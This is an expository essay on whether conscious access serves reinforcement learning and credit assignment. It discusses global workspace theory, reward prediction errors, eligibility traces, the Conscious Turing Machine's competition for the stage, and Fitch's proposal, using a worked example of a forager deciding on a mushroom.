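# Whether conscious access plays a role in reinforcement learning and credit assignment

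## The question and the ideas behind it

Conscious access is the state in which information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from the rewards and punishments that follow. Several theories of mind link the two. In these theories, the mind is a collection of modules, specialised processes that work in parallel and each handle only part of the situation. The modules send summaries to a single decision process whose contents are available throughout the mind. That process picks an action and then allows the modules that contributed to the choice to be rewarded or blamed according to the outcome. In these theories, the decision process either is conscious access or is served by it.

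The idea has some initial plausibility. An animal has one body, so it has to settle on one act from many partial assessments. When the act goes badly, the animal will do better next time only if the part responsible changes. It remains open whether choosing the act or changing the right part needs a process that spans the whole mind, and whether such a process would have to be conscious. Much depends on what "conscious" means, because the word covers several things that can occur separately.

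### Conscious access and its neighbours

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, start with the example of a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel light is on. The car's electronics already carried the signal, but now the driver can remember it, mention it to a passenger, work out whether the next petrol station is close enough and turn off the road. Having information available in this way is called conscious access. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, explains conscious access by a stage of limited capacity, the global workspace, that sends its current content to all modules at once, a process called broadcast.

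Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes it from access with an example. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. Block's interpretation is that the person experienced the noise all along but could reason and talk about it only from noon. This interpretation relies on introspection, and a sceptic can reply that the brain processed the noise before noon without any experience of it.

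Block also imagines the reverse case, in which a person has access to visual content without experiencing it. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet often guess accurately whether an experimenter showed them an X or an O there. They cannot use this information freely. A thirsty patient, for example, would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block's imagined "superblindsight" patient could prompt himself to guess, and the knowledge would pop into his thoughts without any visual experience. Such patients do not seem to exist, and Block offers the case only to show that access and experience are different concepts.

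Researchers disagree about whether access and phenomenal consciousness ever actually occur separately. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that access and phenomenal content are both necessary for consciousness, so a state with only one of them is unconscious. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replies that this settles by definition what Block treats as an open question. The dispute has limited bearing on credit assignment. Mudrik and colleagues allow that the functions of consciousness may depend entirely on access, in which case a system could perform them without feeling anything. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, limit their account of what consciousness does to access for a similar reason. Experiments on learning mostly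 show what people can report or use, so their results bear first on access, and any conclusion about experience needs further argument.

Access also needs a careful definition. David Chalmers, another philosopher, suggested to Block that it should mean direct availability for global control. Block objected that a slug would then qualify, since it has some machinery for controlling whatever resources it has. The same objection applies to learning. If any signal that reaches most of a simple nervous system counts as consciously accessed, then nearly every animal that learns from reward has conscious access, and the hypothesis is trivially true. Tying access to report and reasoning, as well as to action, avoids this problem.

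Attention is the selection of some information at the expense of the rest. It can operate without consciousness, although people easily confuse the two. *Open and closed loops* gives the example of a spectator who is asked after a performance of *Hamlet* whether the skull came from a sheep. The spectator might answer "I didn't pay attention to it" or "I didn't consciously see that", and mean much the same thing. But Dehaene and colleagues cite experiments in which a flash draws attention although the viewer never becomes aware of it, and others in which attention strengthens the processing of an object that the viewer remains unaware of. Learning that requires attention to a cue may therefore not require conscious access to it.

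Metacognition is monitoring one's own mental states, for example by judging how confident one is. The driver who glimpses the fuel light and then wonders whether it was only a reflection is assessing her own perception. Dehaene and colleagues hold that access and self-monitoring can each occur without the other. This poses a difficulty for the view that conscious access assigns credit, because finding out which of one's own processes failed seems much like self-monitoring. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on research into a language model, classes detecting one's own errors as self-monitoring and treats access as global availability. On that division, showing that a learner tracks its own mistakes would not by itself show that conscious access does the tracking.

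### Learning from the gap between expected and received

The psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats work through puzzles and concluded that animals repeat actions with pleasant results and drop actions with unpleasant ones. Later work showed that reward alone does not drive learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment by Leon Kamin in which rats first learned fully that one cue predicted an outcome. When Kamin then added a second cue, the rats learned nothing about it, although the outcome followed it just as reliably. The outcome no longer surprised the rats, and learning depended on surprise.

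Reinforcement learning puts a number on the surprise, the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward just received, V(state) is the value the learner expected before, and V(next state) is the value it expects now. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is the reward received plus the discounted value now expected, minus the value expected before.

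Suppose a shopper walks to a bakery expecting the visit to be worth 4. She sees fresh loaves through the window, and her expectation rises to 10. She has eaten nothing yet, so r is 0, and with γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. She then adds a fraction of this error, set by her learning rate, to the old value. At a rate of 0.1, the value of walking to that bakery rises from 4 to 4.5. If she buys a loaf and it is worth exactly 10, with nothing more to come, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 and she learns nothing from it. If the customer ahead of her takes the last loaf, the error is −10.

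Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected this quantity to dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys. As Dudhabhate and Costa summarise the result, between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, did not change their firing rate at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Many later experiments replicated the pattern. Others found dopamine neurons that behave quite differently, depending partly on where in the brain they project, so the formula describes only part of the dopamine system well.

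The formula compares only two neighbouring moments, and a small circuit can do that. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used light to switch on one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens of untrained mice. Dopamine neurons responded roughly as the formula predicts, with a burst when the input rose and a dip when it fell, and in single neurons the burst began within 50 milliseconds. So the brain can compute the error without waiting for a brain-wide decision process. The experiment did not test how an error gets divided among modules that disagreed, because the mice had no choice to make.

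A learner can learn what to do, rather than what to expect, by attaching values to actions. *Effort and substance use*, a 2026 study of tobacco use, replaces V(state) with the value of taking a particular action in that state, and V(next state) with the value of the best action available next. The error then changes the value of the action taken. This works when one process chose the action, but it doesn't determine how to divide credit when several modules contributed to the choice.

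### Credit, blame and regret

The online essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in strategy. A company that loses money may face two forms of this problem. Structural credit assignment means finding out which part of the firm was responsible, such as the factory or the sales office. Temporal credit assignment means finding out which earlier decision was responsible for a loss that shows up only now. The essay's example is a learner who takes the critical action at time 12 and sees the payoff at time 32.

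The two problems therefore have different standard algorithms. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) pairs temporal credit assignment with temporal-difference learning, the method built on the formula above, and structural credit assignment with backpropagation, which passes an error backwards through a network to calculate how much each connection contributed. Real learners usually face both problems at once.

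Eligibility traces offer a partial solution that requires little computation. An eligibility trace is a fading local mark of recent activity that lets a later reward change the right connection. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) describes these traces at synapses, the contacts between neurons. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, they leave a decaying mark there. The synapse changes strength only if a further signal, such as a pulse of dopamine representing reward minus expected reward, arrives before the mark has gone. The rate of change equals the mark multiplied by that signal.

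For example, one synapse was active two seconds ago and its mark has faded from 1 to 0.25, while another was silent and has a mark of 0. A signal of −8 then reaches both. If we treat the update as a single step, the first synapse changes by −2 and the second doesn't change. No separate process has to look up which synapse was responsible, because the mark at each synapse already records its recent activity.

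Theorists sometimes call the shared signal "global" because neuromodulators such as dopamine spread widely and, as Gerstner and colleagues note, reach many neurons in parallel. This sense of "global" is easy to confuse with the one in "global workspace". A dopamine pulse of this kind signals to a synapse how well things went, but it doesn't carry content that an animal could report or reason from, such as the smell of the food or the thought of having eaten it. A widely spread reward signal is therefore weak evidence that brains assign credit through conscious access.

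A more elaborate process might help where eligibility traces fall short. *Predecessor Features* (2022) points out that traces give credit only to recent events. They also give no credit to a course of action that could have led to the same state but did not this time, which *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) aims to correct. In addition, a learner that acts gets feedback only on the actions it took. To judge an action it did not take, it needs either to see what the result would have been or to have a model good enough to estimate it.

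The word "regret" has two senses here. Counterfactual regret is the payoff of the best available alternative minus the payoff obtained. If a player opens a box containing 2 coins when the other box held 7, the counterfactual regret is 5. Felt regret is the emotion of seeing that choosing differently would have turned out better. If the second box stays shut, the counterfactual regret is still 5, but the player has no reason to feel regret. A program given the contents of both boxes can also compute the 5 without its designers having to assume that it feels any emotion. Some theorists use felt regret to help explain consciousness itself, but the usefulness of counterfactual regret is not enough to support that view.

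### A mushroom, four claims and three strengths

A forager finds a mushroom. Three modules respond, each with an output and a weight that sets how much that output counts towards the choice.

| Module | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | eat | 6 |
| Sight | leave it | 3 |
| Habit | eat | 1 |

Eating the mushroom turns out to be worth −10. Leaving it would have been worth 0.

The hypothesis about conscious access makes four claims about a case like this:

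- The stage claim: smell, sight and habit send summaries to a shared stage.
- The selection claim: that stage selects the action.
- The credit claim: after the outcome, the stage supplies the credit or distributes it among the modules.
- The consciousness claim: what happens on the stage is conscious access.

Any of these can be true while others are false. The forager could reach a decision without a stage if the modules competed for control of the hand and the strongest won. Dehaene and colleagues think bacteria may decide in roughly this way, but argue that it fails once an organism has to bridge delays or hold back a short-term tendency for the sake of a longer plan. Or the summaries might meet on a stage that picks the action but plays no part in learning, which would depend on a shared reward signal and local eligibility traces. A central process might also divide up the −10 without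 the forager having access to any of it, and she might notice only that such mushrooms no longer tempt her.

The claim about consciousness has three versions, the weakest of which is that conscious access helps credit assignment. The forager would learn more quickly or more accurately if she were aware of the smell, the bite and the illness, but she would still learn something without that awareness. Better learning with awareness than without would support this version, provided that attention and stimulus strength did not explain the difference. It would not show that credit assignment is the function of conscious access, just as the fact that sleep helps learning does not show that learning is the function of sleep.

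A stronger version holds that credit assignment requires conscious access. One solid case in which the right module changes without awareness would refute this for that kind of learning. Dehaene and colleagues, though they favour a global workspace, wrote in 2017 that human reinforcement learning appears to proceed even when cues or rewards are not consciously perceived. A defender can reasonably limit the claim to harder cases, such as long delays or actions not taken, if they name those cases before the results come in.

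The strongest version of the idea is that conscious access consists in this kind of credit assignment. It parallels the view of Dehaene and Naccache, who hold that being conscious of information is its entry into the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", and conclude that a machine could in principle do the same. By parallel reasoning, any system that assigned credit through a shared stage would have conscious access, whatever its parts were made of. The view also implies that no one could have conscious access to something that played no part in assigning credit, which looks wrong. The driver has access to the fuel light as soon as she notices it, before anything has gone well or badly. A defender might say that access consists in being *available* for later credit, but an eligibility trace is also available for later credit, so the defender has to explain what the light has that the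 trace lacks. The natural answer is that the driver can report the light and reason about it, but that is the ordinary definition of conscious access, which does not involve credit.

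## From many modules to one decision

Baars explained the global workspace by comparing the mind to a theatre. Actors perform on a small, lit stage while a huge audience of unconscious specialists watches from the dark. The specialists compete to put material on the stage, and whatever gets there reaches all of them. In the mushroom example, smell, sight and habit are specialists in the audience. Two of them would put "eat" on the stage, and the third would put "leave it" there.

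### Competition, ignition and broadcast

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) summarises how Baars thought material reaches the stage. Each module's signal has a level of activation, which modules can raise by supporting the signal together. Even a highly activated signal stays on the stage only if the modules that receive the broadcast respond to it positively, which they do when it carries information that is new and useful to them. Baars used this condition to explain why people stop noticing things they have got used to, such as a humming fridge.

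Experiments on binocular rivalry illustrate the limited capacity of consciousness. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, the viewer sees the two pictures alternate rather than seeing a blend or both at once. This is good evidence that two incompatible interpretations of a scene cannot both be conscious at the same time, but it is weaker evidence about action, since the viewer has nothing to decide.

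Baars located the stage mainly in the reticular formation of the brainstem and in parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. According to *The Neuronal Workspace Model* (Changeux and Dehaene, 2008), he mentioned connections between cortical areas only in passing. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) proposed instead that the stage consists of cortical neurons with long axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells. These neurons are scattered over much of the cortex and are especially common in its frontal and parietal regions. No single area receives input from all the others, so the proposed stage is a network rather than a single area. It connects five kinds of module, which handle perception, movement, long-term memory, attention and evaluation (whether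 something is good or bad). Workspace neurons also send signals back to the modules, amplifying some and suppressing others.

In this neuronal version, a signal enters the workspace through a sudden change called ignition. Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, describes two waves of activity. In the first, a stimulus sets off unconscious processing that passes from lower to higher areas. If the stimulus is weak or attention is elsewhere, this activity fades. Otherwise, a second wave follows, in which higher areas send back signals that strengthen activity in the lower ones, which in turn drive the higher ones harder. Past a threshold, this loop sustains itself, one pattern of activity takes over the workspace, and inhibition silences the remaining workspace neurons. The pattern can then outlast the stimulus.

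Some of the evidence for a threshold comes from the attentional blink, in which people miss a target that appears shortly after another target. In an experiment that Changeux and Dehaene describe, volunteers watched a rapid stream of letters and then moved a cursor along a scale to show how well they had seen a particular word. They could have chosen any point between "not seen" and "maximal visibility", but their answers were all-or-none. The brain's electrical responses to seen and unseen words were the same at first and diverged only at about 270 milliseconds. These results fit ignition well, at least for what people can report.

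### A workspace trained by reward

The 1998 paper also contains a computer simulation in which reward and punishment act directly on the workspace. The task is the Stroop test, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "blue" in green ink, and must name the ink colour. People find this hard because reading is the stronger habit.

The simulated network had four units for the words, four for the ink colours and four for the possible spoken answers. Direct connections ran from each word and each colour to its name, and the connections from words were stronger. A set of workspace units, with initially random connections to and from the modules, could amplify or suppress the word and colour units. After every answer, the network received a reward signal R of +1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. This signal had three effects:

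- It changed the lasting connections between excitatory units. The change was a small constant × R × (activity of the sending unit) × (2 × activity of the receiving unit − 1), with activities running from 0 to 1.
- It changed how stable the workspace's current pattern was. After an error, connections between active units temporarily lost half their strength. Otherwise they recovered a fifth of what they had lost.
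- It changed vigilance, a signal that makes the whole workspace more excitable. Vigilance fell by a tenth after a correct answer and rose halfway to its maximum after an error.

Suppose a pattern of workspace activity produces a wrong answer. The connections holding the pattern together drop from full strength to 0.5, while vigilance rises, say from 0.4 to 0.7. The old pattern is fragile and the workspace is excitable, so a different pattern is likely to replace it. If that one produces a correct answer, the weakened connections recover to 0.6 and vigilance falls to 0.63, so the workspace settles.

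The simulation ran for 200 trials. Simple colour naming and word reading needed no workspace activity. When the researchers switched to the Stroop task without warning after trial 20, the network kept reading the words and made a string of errors. For about the next 30 trials, the workspace passed through one pattern after another until it settled on one that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. In repeated runs with different starting connections, the search took between 5 and 50 trials and always found such a pattern. For a while, any lapse in workspace activity caused an error. The direct connections then gradually took over, until the network could name the ink colour correctly without workspace activity.

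The researchers had not built in any units that represented the rule "name the ink", so the network learned the rule from reward alone. *Apophatic science*, a later discussion of what such models can explain, describes the simulated workspace as a forum in which reward and vigilance signals meet the input. This is a fair description, and it implies that the workspace receives the reward signal. That signal, +1 or −1, came from outside and went to the workspace and the modules alike. The workspace did not calculate it, assign it to particular modules or pass it on. Reward trained the workspace, which is almost the reverse of the claim that the workspace supplies or distributes credit.

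The workspace did affect what the modules learned, though, by changing which units were active when the reward arrived. Suppose the word "blue" appears in green ink and the network has found the right pattern. The green colour unit and the answer "green" are both fully active, so with R at +1 their connection grows by the full constant. The workspace has suppressed the unit for the word "blue" to, say, 0.2, and the answer "blue" is inactive, so the connection between those two shrinks by a fifth of the constant. Because the workspace keeps the correct route active when the reward arrives, a local rule much like the eligibility traces described earlier can strengthen that route without any part of the network comparing the two.

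Changeux and Dehaene propose that the workspace's content can also activate the evaluation circuits before any outcome arrives, and they cite a brain-imaging study in support. Volunteers had to find a hidden sequence of four key presses by trial and error. Activity in the frontal and parietal cortex was high during the search and collapsed once they knew the sequence. When they could deduce the answer, this activity collapsed before the external reward that would have confirmed it. If the workspace can trigger an internal signal that an answer is right, it contributes to the reward signal as well as receiving it. But the result doesn't show that the workspace determines which module gets the credit.

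The simulation also doesn't show that any of this has to be conscious. Its designers wrote that it covered only features of effortful tasks and was not meant as "an exhaustive description" of a conscious workspace. The reward also came right after each answer, so learning never required tracing an error to one of several earlier steps.

### The competition in the Conscious Turing Machine

Ignition explains how one signal can take over, but it doesn't give the odds that any particular module will win, so a more abstract model is useful. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) turns Baars's theatre into a mathematical object called the Conscious Turing Machine, which has more than ten million modules and a stage that holds one item at a time. Blum and Blum, who are computer scientists, don't offer it as a model of the brain. They define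 conscious awareness in the machine as the moment when all modules receive the broadcast, which is close to conscious access as defined here, and they treat the feeling of being conscious separately.

At every tick of a clock, each module submits a packet of information called a chunk, which has six parts:

- the address of the module that made it
- the time at which the module made it
- the gist, a short message in a code that all modules share
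- the weight, a positive or negative number
- the intensity, which starts as the size of the weight without its sign
- the mood, which starts as the weight with its sign.

An earlier version, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2021), describes the size of the weight as the module's own estimate of how important it is to get the chunk onto the stage. A learning rule inside each module later corrects these estimates.

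The chunks then enter a knockout tournament. Neighbouring chunks compete in pairs, and each winner moves up one level to face the winner of the next pair, until a single chunk reaches the stage. A competition function f gives each chunk a score, which in the simplest case is its intensity. A coin-flip neuron decides each contest at random, with the higher score more likely to win. If the two scores are a and b, the first chunk wins with probability a/(a + b), or 1/2 if both scores are 0.

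The winning chunk keeps its address, time, gist and weight, but its intensity and mood each become the sum of its own and the loser's. This makes the tournament fair if f is additive, meaning that the score of the chunk that moves up equals the sum of the two competing chunks' scores. Blum and Blum state a theorem that, in this case, a chunk reaches the stage with probability equal to its starting score divided by the total of all starting scores.

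In the mushroom example, smell has a score of 6, sight 3 and habit 1. A full tree needs four places, so the fourth gets an empty chunk with a score of 0.

1. Smell meets sight. Smell wins with probability 6/9 and sight with probability 3/9. Whichever wins now carries a score of 9.
2. Habit meets the empty chunk and is certain to win. It carries a score of 1.
3. The chunk carrying 9 meets the chunk carrying 1 and wins with probability 9/10.

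Smell's chance of reaching the stage is 6/9 × 9/10 = 0.6, sight's is 3/9 × 9/10 = 0.3, and habit's is 0.1. The 9s cancel, and totals cancel this way in a tree of any size, because the total a chunk carries out of one contest is the numerator in the next. Each chunk's chance is therefore its own starting score divided by the sum of all the starting scores.

If winners carried only their own scores instead of the sums, the result would depend on which modules were next to each other. Sight would reach the stage 25 per cent of the time in the arrangement above, but about 39 per cent of the time if smell competed with habit in the first round. Modules in a brain can't change places, so a module could fail to reach the stage just because of its position.

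The choice of function also affects which chunks reach the stage. Suppose sight's weight is −3, because its message is a warning, while smell's is +6 and habit's is +1. With intensity as the score, the signs make no difference. But the theorem also covers functions of the form intensity + d × mood, where d is a fixed number between −1 and 1. In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024), d is the machine's "disposition". At d = 0.5, the scores are 9 for smell, 1.5 for sight and 1.5 for habit, and sight's chance falls from 0.3 to 0.125. At d = 1, sight's score is 0, so the warning never reaches the stage. The size of the mood alone would be a bad function, because two neighbouring chunks with weights of +100 and −100 would cancel each other out and neither would reach the stage, however urgent.

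The theorem gives the odds that a *message* reaches the stage, not the odds of an action. Smell and habit both favour eating, so an "eat" message reaches the forager's stage seven times in ten. A weighted vote would choose eating every time, by 7 to 3, but the machine doesn't add up votes, and "leave it" reaches the stage the other three times. When smell wins, the broadcast carries smell's address and doesn't show that habit agreed. Every module also receives the summed intensity and mood, here 10 and 4, which show how strong and how positive the submissions were overall but not which module submitted what.

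### Making summaries comparable

The mushroom example assumed that smell's 6 and sight's 3 were on the same scale. Shea, a philosopher, and Frith, a neuroscientist, argue in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* that this can't be taken for granted. They point out that specialised systems work with detailed information, perhaps a range of possibilities with a probability for each. The workspace can't hold all that, so a module sends a compressed summary, typically a single best guess, which on its own doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

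Shea and Frith give the example of deciding whether to shake someone's hand. The system for reaching and grasping estimates how easy the handshake would be, and the system for social understanding estimates whether the other person expects one. The summaries from these two systems are about different things and come in different units. Shea and Frith argue that each summary needs an estimate of confidence, which works as a common currency and lets the decision process give more weight to the more reliable summary.

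The difference can reverse a decision. If smell estimates the value of eating the mushroom at +8 and sight estimates it at −6, the plain average is +1, so the forager eats. But suppose smell's estimates are typically off by 4 and sight's by only 2. A standard way to combine such estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the typical error. Smell then gets a weight of 1/16 and sight a weight of 1/4. The combined estimate is (8 × 1/16 − 6 × 1/4) ÷ (1/16 + 1/4) = −3.2, so the forager doesn't eat the mushroom.

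Confidence is also different from importance. In one of their examples, someone thinks of buying her nephew a Hershey bar and remembers that he is allergic to nuts. She has little confidence that the bar is free of nuts, but she is quite sure that she would regret it if he had a reaction, so she doesn't buy it. The Conscious Turing Machine doesn't separate the two. In the 2024 version, a chunk's single value can express its importance, urgency, confidence or sentiment, so the tournament treats a high value the same way whether it reflects a module's certainty or high stakes.

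Shea and Frith accept that a system could reason and decide without tracking reliability, though they say its decisions would then not be the best possible. They also accept that unconscious processes use confidence, as when the brain automatically combines vision and touch. So the need for confidence doesn't show that there must be a shared stage. Their stronger and more disputable claim is that everything in the workspace carries a confidence estimate, which conflicts with the view of Dehaene and colleagues that access and self-monitoring can occur separately. In support, they cite a brain signal that appears about 100 milliseconds after a mistake, provided the person consciously saw the stimulus, even when nobody has asked for a judgement of confidence. They also cite an experiment in which manipulating unrelated items in working memory made people worse at judging their own accuracy,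 while merely holding the items in mind did not. Both results fit their view, but neither comes close to testing every item in the workspace, and they acknowledge that an exhaustive test would be difficult.

### Does the stage choose the action?

In the account so far, the stage receives messages, broadcasts them and perhaps compares them. The selection claim adds that the stage also determines what the animal does.

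Deliberate choice is the best case for the view that decisions require conscious access. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), Dehaene and Naccache list three tasks that they think require consciousness: keeping information in mind for a long time, combining mental operations in new ways, and producing intentional behaviour spontaneously. Someone deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom, who has to weigh a half-remembered warning against the time since her last meal, seems to need all the relevant facts in one place. In the Stroop simulation, too, the network could not reliably name the ink colour until the workspace became active. Even simple colour naming needed workspace activity when the network had to wait before answering.

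Studies of brain damage support the same conclusion. Shea and Frith describe patients with visual form agnosia, who have trouble recognising shapes but can reach accurately for an object in front of them. These patients do badly when they reach for the object from memory once it has disappeared. Patients with optic ataxia, by contrast, reach poorly for a visible object but improve after a delay. Immediate and delayed actions therefore rely on partly separate systems, and only delayed action seems to depend on the kind of working memory that Shea and Frith link to the workspace.

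Baars based his account of how a conscious goal could turn into movement on William James's idea that the thought of an action tends to produce the action unless another thought gets in the way. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Baars held that a conscious goal automatically recruits "effectors", unconscious processes that carry it out, unless a conflicting conscious goal inhibits them. If "eat" is on the forager's stage, her hand starts to move, and it stops if the thought of poison takes over in time. On this account, the stage selects the action without weighing the options, because whatever goal occupies it is carried out by default.

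Baars inspired the Conscious Turing Machine, but it departs from his model here. Blum and Blum removed his central executive, which gives directions, arguing that ordinary modules can supply whatever directions are needed. Their stage is "merely a buffer and broadcasting station" and does no processing. Modules receive sensory input and send commands to the muscles directly. They can also form direct links with each other that bypass the stage. A cyclist swerving to avoid a car can't wait for a broadcast. With ten million modules and ten clock ticks a second, a message would take about 2.4 seconds to be broadcast, or 0.7 seconds if ten chunks instead of two met in each contest. Blum and Blum say that if the broadcasts stopped after enough links had formed, the machine could carry on as an "unconscious zombie".

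Winning the tournament also does not settle what the machine will do. Blum and Blum note that the winning chunk may contain one module's proposed decision when others proposed something else, so the decision "may *not* have been fully made" at the time of the broadcast. For example, the module that controls the hand gets the message "eat" but may also have a direct link to sight, and what the hand does depends on that module.

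Even the Stroop simulation supports the selection claim less than it first appears to. The workspace influenced the answer by strengthening the colour units and weakening the word units, but the usual competition among the answer units still selected "green".

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls distinguishes several routes to action. Some actions are reflexes or habits that a stimulus sets off. Others aim at a reward that the animal has learned to value. A further route, the only one Rolls ties to consciousness, is explicit reasoning about a plan. If the forager picks the mushroom from habit, her action takes the first route, and a theory of how the stage selects actions does not cover it. Work on unseen stimuli also suggests that processing can get far towards action without access. Dehaene and colleagues cite brain-imaging evidence that words flashed too briefly to see can set off a chain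 of processing that ends in the motor cortex. Dehaene adds that unseen stimuli can even nudge people towards holding back a response or switching tasks, but he stresses that these effects are tiny and attributes them to a brief, failed ignition.

The choice could plausibly happen instead in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, without a broadcast to every module. On a widely held account, their output neurons constantly inhibit possible movements. When signals from the cortex favour one movement strongly enough, the striatum, their main input structure, lifts the inhibition on that movement while the others stay blocked. Dopamine adjusts the strength of the striatum's incoming connections, so the same structure can both select actions and learn from their results.

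Defenders of the workspace can reply that it works together with the basal ganglia. Changeux and Dehaene list the basal ganglia among the motor circuits connected to the workspace. In the study of hidden key sequences, parts of the striatum became active along with the frontal cortex, and activity in some of those parts varied with whether the reward prediction error was positive or negative. The workspace might supply the candidates, or add weight to one of them, while the basal ganglia control the final release. But Changeux and Dehaene acknowledge that their detailed model of conscious access left out these reward networks below the cortex, so it can't show how the work is divided.

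The selection claim is therefore most plausible for choices that are new, delayed or opposed to a strong habit, and even then the stage may only influence a decision that is made elsewhere. This creates a problem for assigning credit. Suppose smell's "eat" is on the forager's stage while habit, acting through the basal ganglia, moves her hand. The broadcast then comes from a module that didn't cause the action, and a learning process that relied on it would assign the credit or blame to smell instead of habit.

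## Telling the modules which action was taken

One way to avoid blaming modules for an action they didn't cause is to broadcast a record of what the body did. In a short 2022 commentary, the cognitive biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch proposed that consciousness evolved to provide this record.

### Fitch's argument

Fitch was responding to a critique of integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by the way a system integrates information. He objected that the theory allows several consciousnesses in one brain and then rules them out by an axiom. He wanted to derive the unity of experience from a job that the brain has to do. His argument has five steps:

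1. A vertebrate brain contains thousands of groups of neurons that work in parallel, and some of them produce rival answers to the same question. One group may interpret a pattern of light as a predator while another interprets it as a pile of leaves. Other groups compute rival actions, such as fighting and fleeing.
2. All these groups share one body, which carries out only one of the rival actions. The winner emerges from a competition spread across the brain.
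3. Each group has only local information, so it has no way to tell whether the body carried out its proposal or a rival's.
4. To learn from the outcome, the groups therefore need a brain-wide report of what the body did and what happened next.
5. Consciousness provides this report. It tags the computation that the body carried out, and local circuits use the tag to adjust their own connections.

Fitch accepts a version of the credit and consciousness claims but not the selection claim, because he thinks the competition is over by the time the conscious report appears. He compares his view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "multiple drafts" model, in which experience is also put together after the event. Fitch thinks the report can still improve later actions, though it comes too late to change the current one.

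The unity of experience is supposed to follow from the second step. Only one of the many possible actions happened, so the report has a single content at any moment. Because the body does one thing after another, the reports form a sequence. This would explain why experience seems to be a single stream although the brain does thousands of things at once. It would also explain why most of that activity stays unconscious, since rejected proposals never enter the report.

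The derivation depends on how we count actions. A commuter can walk, chew gum and argue on the phone at once, and each activity has its own outcomes. Learning would work better with separate records for legs, jaw and speech than with a single one, because a stumble would then not count against the argument. Sharing a body makes a single record necessary only where the options exclude each other, as eating a mushroom and leaving it do.

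Much of experience also involves no action, as when someone lies on the grass and watches clouds. Fitch covers such cases by treating the winning interpretation of a scene as a chosen computation too. But credit assignment needs an outcome, and a cloud-watcher often never learns whether an interpretation was right.

### What a record of the action is worth

The mushroom example shows how a record of the action taken helps the modules. The forager ate the mushroom, and the reward prediction error was −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of a module blamed for the error falls by 0.1 × 10 = 1.

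| Module | Proposal | Weight before | Weight if all active modules take the blame | Weight if only "eat" modules take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | eat | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Sight | leave it | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Habit | eat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sight's chance of winning | | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Without a record of which action was taken, every active module's weight falls by 1. Sight correctly proposed not eating, but its chance of winning still drops from 3/10 to 2/7, so the illness makes the forager slightly more likely to eat such a mushroom again. If the error stays at −10 and weights can't fall below 0, two more such meals leave weights of 3, 0 and 0, and she then always eats. With a record, only the weights of modules that proposed eating fall. Sight's chance rises to 3/8, and to 1/2 after two more such meals.

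The perverse result depends on subtracting the same amount from each weight. If unmarked punishment instead reduced every weight by 10%, each module's chance of winning would stay the same, so the forager would neither get worse nor learn anything.

A record of the action also doesn't determine how to divide the blame among the modules that proposed it. Smell had six times the weight of habit, but both lose 1, which reduces habit's weight to zero and raises smell's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.63. A fairer division needs another rule, such as the "sleeping experts" rule that the Conscious Turing Machine uses.

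An experiment on macaques suggests that real brains keep track of both marked and unmarked reward. *Ultrasound modulation of macaque prefrontal cortex selectively alters credit assignment–related activity* distinguishes the reward that a particular choice caused from the "global reward state", a rough estimate of how good things were when the animal chose. When the researchers used ultrasound to disrupt a prefrontal region called area 47/12o, the monkeys lost some of the link between rewards and particular choices. Their choices no longer followed the values of the options, and they made poorer decisions. Activity related to the global reward state, in the neighbouring anterior insula, remained intact and now determined what the monkeys did.

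A module whose proposals vary can learn from unmarked reward by comparing the average reward that follows each proposal, so Fitch goes too far in calling the brain-wide report a computational necessity. Suppose sight proposes "eat" on half its encounters with this kind of mushroom and "leave it" on the other half, while smell and habit always propose "eat". When sight proposes "eat", the forager always eats, and the reward is −10. When sight proposes "leave it", the forager still eats seven times in ten, so the average reward is 0.7 × −10 = −7. Over many encounters, sight could learn that "leave it" is the better proposal without any report of which action the forager took.

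Learning this way is slow, because seven out of ten correct proposals still end in punishment. It also gets slower as the number of modules grows. For a module that wins one time in a thousand, the averages would be −10 and −9.99, and ordinary variation in outcomes would hide the difference for a very long time. With a record of the action, the module could compare −10 with 0. So a large parallel system has good reason to mark the action it took, even though some learning is possible without this.

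### Unconscious ways to mark the action

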